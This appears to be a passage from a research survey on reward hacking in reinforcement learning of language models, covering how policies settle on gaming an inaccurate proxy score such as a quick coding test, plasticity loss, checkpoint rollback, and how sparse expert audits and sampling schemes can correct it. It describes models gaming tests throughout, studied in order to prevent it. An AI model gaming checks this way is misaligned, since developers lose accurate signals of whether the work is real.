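Supervised training caused this damage, and it moved the weights much further than the reinforcement learning did. A policy that has settled on behavior that an inaccurate proxy score rewards may therefore have lost less plasticity than these figures suggest. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) finds the same loss of plasticity in language models with more than 100 million parameters, and its results suggest that scale delays the loss but does not prevent it.

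### A collapse that outlasted its cause

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, July 2026; not the Wang who ran the arithmetic experiments) reports the clearest failed attempts to recover a settled policy. The agents did household tasks in a text simulation. They earned 10 points for finishing a task and up to 0.1 extra points per task for predicting what they would observe next.

The agents nevertheless learned to make their surroundings predictable. Prediction accuracy reached nearly 100% and task success fell to about zero in models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. A collapsed agent visited 1.25 locations per task, compared with 4.6 for a healthy one, and mostly repeated its previous action. It also made far fewer invalid moves, so it looked better behaved. The collapse happened because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which inflated the tiny prediction reward whenever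 every attempt in a group failed. The case is therefore only a loose analogy for a policy that has settled on maximizing an inaccurate proxy score.

Wang tried several ways of rescuing the agents or preventing the collapse:

| Change to training | Timing | Task success at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 120 further steps, nothing changed | After collapse | 0% |
| Prediction reward lowered slowly to zero | Decline began when it had fallen by a third | 0% |
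| Division by the standard deviation removed | 70 steps after success first reached zero | 0% |
| Prediction reward lowered quickly to zero | Finished during the early gains | 40.1% |
| Division by the standard deviation removed | From the start | 51.6% |

*The first row is for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and the others are for the four-billion-parameter model, which reached between 39% and 52% without a prediction reward.*

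The four-billion-parameter agent's success rate peaked at 34% at step 25 and began its lasting decline at about step 45. Removing the prediction reward worked only before that decline. When it was removed later, every attempt was already failing, so all attempts in a group earned the same task reward and the policy had nothing to learn from. More audits would not have helped, because the task reward was already accurate.

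Tests of 50 to 120 steps, most on single runs, are weak evidence that a collapse is irreversible. Wang also trained an eight-billion-parameter agent on the same predictions through a separate loss instead of the reward. In one run, the agent scored zero at three evaluations in a row, then recovered without intervention and ended at 72%. Two other runs with the same settings ended at zero, one after 130 steps without a success.

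Entropy rose again after the collapse, to between 0.39 and 0.52, while success stayed at zero. Entropy probably rose because a penalty pulled the policy back toward the original model's level of randomness. A developer who watched only entropy would have concluded that the agent was recovering.

### Warning signs before the collapse

Wang also built an early-warning rule that raises an alarm once three things have happened:

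- Entropy has declined.
- Prediction accuracy has reached 95%.
- The average task has lasted at least 95% of the maximum number of moves.

Wang set the thresholds on four collapsed runs and then tested the rule on 14 others. The rule detected all three collapses, 73, 53 and 13 steps in advance, and raised at most one false alarm in the 11 healthy runs. Entropy alone would have been less reliable, since in one healthy run it fell to 0.04 just before the success rate jumped from 28% to 59%.

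The third condition is important, and it has no obvious equivalent in the coding example. A household task ends when the agent succeeds, so a task that runs to the limit is a sign of failure that can be seen without an audit. There is no similar sign when a program games the quick test.

The lead times are also short when audits are rare. These runs produced 32 attempts per step, so at one audit per 1,000 attempts, an expert would have judged on average between 0.4 and 2.3 attempts during the lead time. An alarm is therefore useful mainly as a signal to stop training, save the current policy or pay for extra audits.

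### Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint

Tai and colleagues use an alarm to undo part of the run. Their web-research agent, described in October 2026, had a tool limit that grew during training to 75 rounds per question. Let H̄(u) and ā(u) be the moving averages of entropy and of the outcome score at update u, taken over w updates. The rollback starts when

H̄(u − w) − H̄(u) ≥ δ_H and |ā(u) − ā(u − w)| ≤ δ_a

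for several checks in a row. In words, entropy has dropped by at least δ_H while the score has barely changed.

The reported run resumed from the step 20 checkpoint, with both the policy and the optimiser's state, which holds running averages of past gradients, restored. The entropy bonus was raised to 0.005 and the learning rate lowered from 2 × 10^−6 to 1.5 × 10^−6. Entropy eventually recovered. At step 25 the agent scored 42.3% on a web-browsing benchmark, more than the original run achieved without the rollback.

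This is encouraging, but it is a single rescue over five steps that changed the starting point, the bonus and the learning rate together. The size of the gain is also uncertain. The rescued checkpoint scored 42.3% with up to 75 rounds of tool use, but 35.7% with 50. Tai and colleagues specify the 75-round limit for the rescued run's score but not for the original run's, so part of the gain may come from the higher limit.

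Rollback has an advantage over continuing training because an early enough checkpoint removes all three obstacles at once. It also lets the developer use the weaker exploration that prevents a collapse instead of the stronger exploration needed to reverse one.

But if the cheap score is wrong, the trigger can fire too late, because the score keeps rising while the policy learns to game the test and levels off only when gaming dominates. The last checkpoint before the trigger may then be nearly as bad as the current policy. In the two-behaviour example, an audit of the wrong behaviour A had a hundred times more effect when A's share was 90% than when it was 99.9%, so the developer should return to a checkpoint from well before the trigger fired.

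Audits can locate a suitable checkpoint. If 29 random outputs from a checkpoint are all wrong, probably fewer than 10% of its outputs are right, since a higher share would produce that result less than 5% of the time. If the developer has saved 50 checkpoints and the right behaviour has become steadily rarer, a binary search takes about six tests of 29 audits each, or 174 audits. A run with 512 outputs per step and one audit per 1,000 outputs would take 340 steps to supply that many.

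Retraining from the checkpoint needs more audits, smaller steps or a better score. Otherwise, the same proxy score will lead the policy back to the same behaviour.

### Repeated independent runs

A developer can also train several policies from the start and keep the best. Fast methods such as the natural policy gradient sometimes settle permanently on a worse behaviour, but which runs fail depends partly on chance. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* proves that, with probability 1 − δ, the best of O(log(1/δ)) independent runs converges exponentially fast to the best policy.

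The logarithm comes from multiplying failure probabilities. If each run fails with probability q, all K runs fail with probability q^K, which is at most δ when

K ≥ log(1/δ) / log(1/q)

At the largest step size that Chung and colleagues tested, 22% of runs ended on the worse behaviour. At that rate, three independent runs would all fail about 1.1% of the time, and four about 0.2%. If 95% of runs failed, it would take 90 runs to bring the chance that they all fail below 1%. In the theorem, this difference appears only in the constant.

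The theorem also assumes noiseless rewards, but rare audits make rewards noisy, and a wrong cheap score makes the runs fail together. In the two-behaviour example, each run has a 42% chance of reaching 99% on A before its first audit. With four runs at the same audit rate, the chance that all four do so is only 3%, but they need four times as many audits. If the four runs share the original audit budget, each has an 80% chance of reaching 99% on A before its first audit. The chance that all four do so is then 42% again, so the developer uses four times the computation without making it more likely that any run is audited in time.

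Choosing the best run also takes audits, because the proxy score ranks A above the right behaviour, B. The same number of audits achieves more in evaluation than in training. If each finished policy produces one behaviour 99% of the time, two audits per run will usually identify the good ones. Smaller differences take far more audits to detect. Telling a policy that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 70% of the time takes about 150 audits of each.

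### Whether old audits remain usable

An expert's verdict on an output still holds after the policy changes, but it can become less useful for training. Training on an output from an older policy requires weighting it by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability when it was sampled. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% less likely, that weight is about 0.00004. GRPO avoids such extreme weights by correcting each token separately, but this is only an approximation.

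The approximation works better than one might expect. In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) made 1,024 updates from each large batch of outputs, whereas four is common. With the usual clipping limits, the algorithm ignored more and more tokens and accuracy levelled off early. The model learned quickly at first under much looser limits, but then collapsed.

Tian and colleagues traced the collapse to penalised responses that the policy had almost stopped producing. Once one token in such a response has become extremely unlikely, the policy almost never writes the text that leads to the later tokens, but the algorithm keeps penalising them. Discarding these responses stabilised training. The resulting method matched or beat standard GRPO on four of five models and took about two-thirds as long.

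The developer should therefore discard stored penalties on A once the policy has moved away from A. Stored rewards for B are still worth applying, but they carry little weight if B has become rare. Returning to a checkpoint from around the time of the audit solves this, because the policy's probabilities are then close to those it had when it produced the output.

Mixing old and new data also helps. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (Yoo, Park and colleagues, 2026) keeps all the fresh outputs in each batch and adds stored ones with large advantages. This method beat plain GRPO and simpler forms of replay at three model sizes. *Headroom-Drift Replay* (2026) reports that a run with replay seemed to enter entropy collapse later, but notes that this alone is weak evidence of more stable learning.

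When audits are rare, the correction for each audited output is already scaled up by dividing it by the audit rate, so replaying the output ten times at full strength counts the correction ten times instead of once. Dividing the correction among the replays would avoid this and might also reduce the overshooting that a single huge penalty causes.

After a restart, old audits are most useful for repairing the proxy score. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses human feedback to learn a correction to a faulty reward. The repaired reward also worked for new policies trained from scratch, most reliably when they trained for as many steps as the policies used in the repair. McKinney and colleagues had earlier found that rewards learned during one training run can fail when used to train a new policy, so a repaired score still needs audits.

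### The cost of each option

Suppose a developer discovers at step 5,000 that a coding model games the quick test 99.9% of the time, and that the checkpoint from step 500 still solves the task in 10% of its outputs.

| Option | Training to repeat | Audits needed | Use of stored audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | None, but recovery may be very slow | Many, since each has little effect | Old rewards for B carry little weight |
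| Roll back to step 500 | 4,500 steps | About 174 to find the checkpoint, then regular audits | Those from around step 500 are nearly as good as new |
| Restart | 5,000 steps | Regular audits from the start | Mainly for repairing the cheap score |
| Restart with four runs | 20,000 steps in total | Four times the regular number, plus some to choose a run | Mainly for repairing the cheap score |

Rollback is usually the best choice in a case like this. It uses slightly less computation than a restart and requires few extra audits. It is less attractive if gaming affects only some tasks, because the discarded 4,500 steps then contain useful learning about the others. *Scaling Up RL* describes a milder reset for stalled runs, which keeps the current policy but replaces the reference model that the training penalty pulls it toward and clears the optimiser's state. That may restore progress, but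 it does not bring back behaviours the policy has stopped producing.

Continuing training becomes more practical if the audits reveal a trick that the developer can block in the automatic test. The test then scores every output correctly, and the policy no longer depends on rare audits. If 0.1% of outputs are right and each step has 64 groups of eight outputs, about one group every two steps would still contain a right answer to reward. If the share of right answers has fallen to zero, every output fails the repaired test and GRPO has nothing to learn from, as in Wang's collapsed agents. The developer then has to go back to a checkpoint that still solves the task.

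## Audit rates, timing and choice of outputs

Rolling back or restarting a run discards thousands of steps, so it is better to get enough audits before the policy settles. Two studies show that this can work at audit rates of 5% and 25%. Neither tested a rate near one audit per thousand outputs.

### Auditing one answer in twenty

The strongest evidence comes from Wang's arithmetic study, in which half of the proxy score rewarded the model for copying a classmate's suggestion. The study has 39 runs, three for each setting. Each run had 200 steps of 128 responses, or 25,600 responses. A program stood in for the expert, and at an audit rate of 5% it audited about 1,280 responses per run, or 6.4 per step.

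| Reward | Audit rate | Final accuracy (%) | Average accuracy over the run (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap score only | none | 31.8 | 40.6 |
| Cheap score, ten times the usual penalty for leaving the original model | none | 79.8 | 81.7 |
| Audited rewards substituted without weights | 5% | 32.0 | 42.3 |
| Audited rewards substituted without weights | 20% | 44.8 | 63.7 |
| R₁ (audited rewards only, weighted) | 5% | 97.5 | 90.1 |
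| R₂ (cheap score plus weighted corrections) | 5% | 96.5 | 93.8 |
| True reward for every response | 100% | 98.2 | 96.7 |

The final results for R₁ and R₂ were too close to rank, but R₂ learned faster, as expected from its lower noise. This comparison favors R₂ because it leaves out the 4,096 checked responses that Wang used to fit the proxy score before training. With those included, R₂ used about 5,400 labels at the 5% rate. R₁ used about 5,100 at the 20% rate and had almost the same average accuracy, 93.6%.

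Every run also included a penalty for moving away from the original model, which solved roughly 80% of the problems. The penalty's usual coefficient was 0.02. It can't explain the success, since the run that collapsed had the same penalty. Making the penalty ten times larger mostly kept the model where it started.

There was plenty of time for audits to affect the policy before its accuracy fell. A policy that stayed at 80% accuracy on the cheap score for about 37 steps and then dropped straight to 32% would have the observed average of 40.6%. At the 5% rate, it would receive about 235 audits in those 37 steps. Wang's algorithm also avoids one of GRPO's problems, because it subtracts the average reward of the other responses to a prompt but does not divide by the standard deviation.

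### How accepted errors grow and how audits reverse them

Moya and colleagues analyse a check that passes every right answer and some wrong ones. Let p be the share of outputs that pass, and q the share of passing outputs that are wrong. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the average gradients of the log-probability for right answers, wrong answers that pass, and failing answers. Under the average update, the log-odds z = log(q/(1 − q)) change at the rate

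dz/dt = p(1 − p) [(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖²]

The second term in the brackets is never negative. For given gradients it grows with q, so wrong answers reinforce themselves more strongly as they become more common. The first term is positive if the changes that favour right answers over failing ones also favour wrong passing answers over right ones. If the first term is negative and large enough to outweigh the second, q falls.

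A rise in q, the share of passing answers that are wrong, doesn't always make the model less accurate, because the pass rate p rises too. Accuracy is p(1 − q), which falls only when p · dq/dt exceeds (1 − q) · dp/dt. In a simulated bandit, the result depended on the initial value of q. Accuracy rose throughout when q started at 10%, rose and then fell when it started at 30%, and fell throughout when it started at 50%.

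The record of prompts, outputs and cheap scores isn't enough to determine which of these is happening, and Moya and colleagues prove that no correction calculated from it can guarantee fewer wrong answers without losing right ones. The correction would be the same if the right and wrong passing answers were swapped, so it would then affect the right answers as it had affected the wrong ones. The same holds for entropy bonuses and penalties for moving away from the original model.

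Their remedy, *projected audit correction*, adds audits of passing outputs to GRPO:

1. Use all the outputs to estimate g, the direction that raises the pass rate fastest.
2. Use the audited errors, each weighted by 1/ρ, to estimate h, the direction that raises the share of wrong passing answers fastest.
3. Remove the part of h that lies along g, which leaves v = h − (g·h/‖g‖²) g.
4. Take the usual GRPO step, then take a step against v.

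A small step against v leaves the pass rate almost unchanged, so any probability that wrong passing answers lose goes to right ones. The full guarantee requires audits that cover every kind of accepted error the policy produces, but partial coverage can work if the audited errors point in a similar direction to the rest.

The method was tested on Qwen2-0.5B, which had to replace each of six digits with a two-digit code. The check covered only the last two of the twelve output digits, and every prompt contained a hint with those two right and the others wrong. The model was first fine-tuned on a mixture of 30% right answers, 30% copied hints and 40% failing answers. Reinforcement learning then ran for 20 rounds of 16 responses.

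| Training | Passing (%) | Right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5 | 30.5 |
| GRPO | 99.4 | 2.2 |
| Projected correction, all passing responses audited | 98.9 | 97.2 |
| Projected correction, a quarter audited | 99.5 | 95.2 |
| Unprojected correction, a quarter audited | 99.5 | 96.1 |

*Results from Moya and colleagues on test prompts, averaged over five seeds.*

Auditing a quarter of the passing responses took only 72 audits per run. The projection made no difference to the final result, but it sped up learning. Under full auditing, accuracy on a small set of monitoring prompts reached 85% after five rounds with the projection and 66% without it.

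The correction step was always at least as long as the GRPO step, so audits still had an effect once every answer in a group passed and GRPO provided no learning signal. The model also started with about three right answers for every four wrong ones that passed, which helped because it had plenty of right answers to shift toward.

### Lower rates

Both studies avoided the failure in much the same way. Audits began with the first update, while the policy still produced many right answers, and several arrived at every step. Lower rates would change the last of these:

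| Study | Lowest rate tested | Audits per run at that rate | At 1 in 100 | At 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | 5% | 1,280 | 256 | 26 |
| Moya and colleagues | 25% | 72 | 2.9 | 0.3 |

At an audit rate of one in 1,000, about three-quarters of the runs in the digit task would have had no audits. Wang's runs would have had about five audits in the first 37 steps, each with a weight of 1,000 instead of 20. Wang also capped the length of every gradient, and the cap would have shrunk these larger corrections much more.

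Bigger batches could make up for a lower audit rate. With 6,400 responses per step, auditing one in 1,000 would again give 6.4 audits per step, and the average update would be about as noisy as in Wang's runs. I expect this to work for an error that recurs across problems, such as copying a suggestion, but nobody has tried it.

### Choosing which outputs to audit

Random audits spend much of the budget on outputs that the cheap score already judged correctly. A developer can instead audit some outputs more often than others, and divide each correction by that output's own audit probability. Suppose outputs of kind i make up a share q_i of the total, the cheap score is wrong by e_i on them, and the expert audits them with probability p_i. The audits then add a variance of

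Σ q_i e_i² (1/p_i − 1)

For a fixed average rate, the variance is smallest when p_i is proportional to e_i, a rule called *Neyman allocation*. For example, suppose the cheap score is wrong by 1 on a known tenth of the outputs and right on the others. Auditing all outputs at a rate of 1% gives a variance of 9.9. Auditing 10% of that tenth and none of the others keeps the average rate at 1% and lowers the variance to 0.9.

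Wang tried a version of this that sorted responses into 30 groups by the number of operations in the problem and by cheap score, then estimated the error in each group from earlier audits. At the 5% rate, average accuracy over the run rose from 93.8% to 94.2%, well within the variation between runs. Also using the earlier audits to recalibrate the cheap score raised accuracy to 94.9%. In a separate analysis, Wang used audits to choose the best of nine checkpoints from each run. Spreading the audits evenly worked slightly better than concentrating them on the leading candidates.

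Neyman allocation reduces noise in the reward, but training depends on noise in the update, which can be very different once a policy has begun to settle. In the two-behaviour example, suppose the policy produces the wrong behaviour A 99% of the time and the right behaviour B 1% of the time. The cheap score is wrong by 1 on A and by 0.5 on B, so Neyman allocation audits A at twice the rate of B. But for the same reward, one output of B moves the log-odds 99 times as far as one output of A. Minimising noise in the update means auditing each behaviour in proportion to its error multiplied by that distance, which makes B's audit rate about 50 times A's. B then receives a third of all audits, compared with 1% under uniform auditing. This reduces the variance of the update about twelvefold relative to uniform auditing, whereas Neyman allocation nearly doubles it.

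To do this, the developer must be able to tell A from B before the audit. Here the proxy score distinguishes them, because A scores 1 and B scores 0.5. In the earlier coding example, a program that solves the task and one that games the test both score 1, so the developer would need another sign, such as unusual code.

The choice can also be between problems. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, trained models on mathematics problems with true answers for a fifth of the problems and majority votes for the rest. They measure the value of a true answer by the *corrective advantage gap*, the distance between the advantages it produces and those that the vote produces:

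‖A_true − A_vote‖

Suppose five of eight answers agree on a wrong result, two are right, and one is wrong in another way. Scoring by majority vote gives the five an advantage of +0.77 and the others −1.29. Scoring by the true answer gives the two right ones +1.73 and the others −0.58. The Euclidean distance between the two sets of advantages is 5.3. If none of the eight is right, the true advantages are all zero and the distance falls to 2.8. A label is therefore more useful while the policy still gives some right answers.

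Nobody can calculate the gap before seeing the true answer, so their method, CARE, predicts it. One small classifier picks out the problems whose majority answer looks most reliable, and CARE keeps those answers for training. A second classifier estimates the gap for the remaining problems. CARE requests true answers where the gap looks largest and drops the rest from training.

| True answers for | 1.7B model | 4B model | 8B model |
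|---|---|---|---|
| No problems (majority votes only) | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| A random 20% | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| The 20% with the largest true gap | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| 20% chosen by CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All problems | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

*Average accuracy in percent on six mathematics benchmarks, from Wang and colleagues.*

Labelling randomly chosen problems worked no better than labelling none, much like the unweighted audits in the arithmetic study. CARE even beat the selection that used the true gap, probably because CARE dropped most of the doubtful problems. Wang and colleagues found that random labelling also worked better when training ignored every unlabelled problem. None of these methods weighted the labels by 1/ρ, so the results don't show how well random labelling would work with the proper weights.

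CARE would be hard to use at much lower audit rates because its classifiers learn from the labels. Each of these runs used about 7,000 true answers, and a rate of one in 1,000 would have supplied about 35. In mathematics, one true answer is also enough to score all eight attempts at a problem, whereas an expert who judges programs has to read each one.

### When the policy limits what the expert sees

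All of these methods choose among outputs that the policy already produces. *Monitored Markov decision processes* describe a more general version of this problem. In an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent moves between states by taking actions and sees the reward for each action. The monitored version adds a second process, the monitor, which determines whether the agent sees a reward. Unseen rewards still count toward the agent's total.

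*Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small coin at the near end and a large one at the far end. The agent sees what a coin is worth only if it has first pressed a button, which carries a penalty. A common approach to exploration, called optimism, starts with a high estimate of every action's value and lowers it when the observed reward is lower. An optimistic agent walks to the nearer coin without seeing its reward, so its estimate stays high and it makes the same choice every time. It never presses the button, because it would incur the penalty and it already expects a high reward without pressing.

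Their remedy makes exploration independent of the estimated rewards. The agent counts how often it has tried each action in each state. Whenever log t / N is above a threshold, where t is the number of steps so far and N is the lowest count, the agent goes to the state with that count and tries the action. With a threshold of 1, an agent at step 10,000 would explore until it had tried every action in every state at least ten times. Parisi and colleagues prove that this converges to the best policy, but their proof covers only problems small enough to list every state and action.

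Random audits are easier than the corridor, because the policy can't avoid them and gives up no reward to get them. But a bonus for rarely tried behaviours can fail in a similar way. If the bonus for behaviour B shrinks each time the policy produces B, then at one audit per 1,000 outputs it may be nearly gone before the expert has judged any example of B. The bonus should shrink only when the expert audits B.

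A narrow policy also makes it harder to correct the proxy score. In *iterative RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), this score comes from a reward model, a network trained to predict human judgements. The developer regularly retrains the reward model on judgements of the current policy's outputs. If 99% of those outputs are A and the rest are B, only about one in 100 judgements will be of B, so the reward model learns very little about B from retraining.

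Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that this feedback can worsen the reward model's errors. The policy moves toward outputs that the reward model overrates, and these dominate the data for the next round. In a simulation with a small neural network as the reward model, the policy first approached the best behaviour and then drifted away from it. Each round added five new samples to a store of 50, so the reward model trained only on the last ten rounds. Collapse was most likely when the network was too small to represent the true reward, and a larger network often helped.

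They trace the problem to a term that ordinary training leaves out, namely the effect of today's outputs on tomorrow's reward model. In its simplest approximate form, the missing term adds

−(r − U)‖∇r‖²

to the reward of each output, where r is the reward model's score, U is the true value, and ∇r is the gradient of the score with respect to the reward model's parameters. Overrated outputs lose reward and underrated ones gain it, most of all where retraining would change the score quickly. Since U is normally unknown, a second version looks at how the reward model's predictions changed in the latest retraining. If an output's score has just fallen, the reward model had probably overrated it.

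Gauthier and colleagues tested both versions on Llama-3.2-1B, with another language model as the human judge. On 817 questions about common misconceptions, the version that used the judge's preferences beat ordinary training by 440 to 256, with 121 ties. The version without them beat it by only 242 to 201, with 374 ties. The first version consults the judge about every candidate output, which isn't feasible when audits are rare. The second is feasible, but it can't adjust the reward of a behaviour that the policy no longer produces.

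### Spending audits early

Wang and Moya and colleagues kept their audit rates constant. A developer with a fixed budget could instead audit more at the start, while the policy is still easy to change. In the two-behaviour example, with eight outputs per step, auditing an average of one output in 1,000 gives about 83 audits over 10,400 steps. The table compares three ways of distributing these audits under the corrected reward R₂, with each correction divided by that step's audit rate, ρ_t.

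| | Uniform | Half in the first 500 steps | All in the first 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit rate, first 500 steps | 0.1% | 1.04% | 2.08% |
| Audit rate afterwards | 0.1% | 0.053% | 0 |
| Weight 1/ρ_t, first 500 steps | 1,000 | 96 | 48 |
| Weight 1/ρ_t afterwards | 1,000 | 1,904 | none |
| Expected audits in the first 108 steps | 0.87 | 9 | 18 |
| Chance of no audit in those steps | 42% | 0.01% | about 0 |
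| Change in the log-odds of A from one early audit of A at 50% | −125 | −12 | −6 |

Moving half the audit budget earlier almost eliminates the risk that the first audit comes after A reaches 99%, at about step 108. It also makes early corrections about ten times smaller, so they overshoot less.

Concentrating audits early leaves B vulnerable later, because the score used between audits still favours A. If B has reached 99.9% when the audit rate drops to 0.053%, A needs about 1,013 steps to draw level again, and there is only a 1.4% chance that no audit arrives in that time. If B has reached just 99%, A needs 108 steps and the chance is 63%. If the whole audit budget is spent early, B loses its lead even from 99.9%, and A reaches 99% about 1,120 steps after the audits stop.

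Lowering the audit rate once B's share is high enough is therefore safer than lowering it on a fixed date. Audits can't measure that share precisely. If the expert judges 42 random outputs and finds no A, A's share is probably below 7%, but it could still be far above 0.1%. The developer needs another way to estimate the shares, such as using the difference between the cheap scores of A and B.

The weights also have to change with the schedule. If the developer keeps a constant weight of 1,000, the expected reward becomes

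Ỹ + 1,000ρ_t (Y − Ỹ)

which ranks A above B whenever ρ_t is below a third of 0.001. This would happen if the developer spent 90% of the budget in the first 500 steps. Afterwards, A would earn 0.89 on average and B 0.55, so even the average update would favour the wrong behaviour.

Early audits can also help repair the cheap score, as in Wang's recalibrated version. If the repair puts B's score above A's, the policy no longer drifts toward A between audits. Smaller errors in the score also make each later correction less noisy. R₁ stops the drift too, but the policy then learns nothing between audits. With large batches, front-loading the audits makes little difference for an error shared across problems, because even the uniform schedule includes plenty of early audits.
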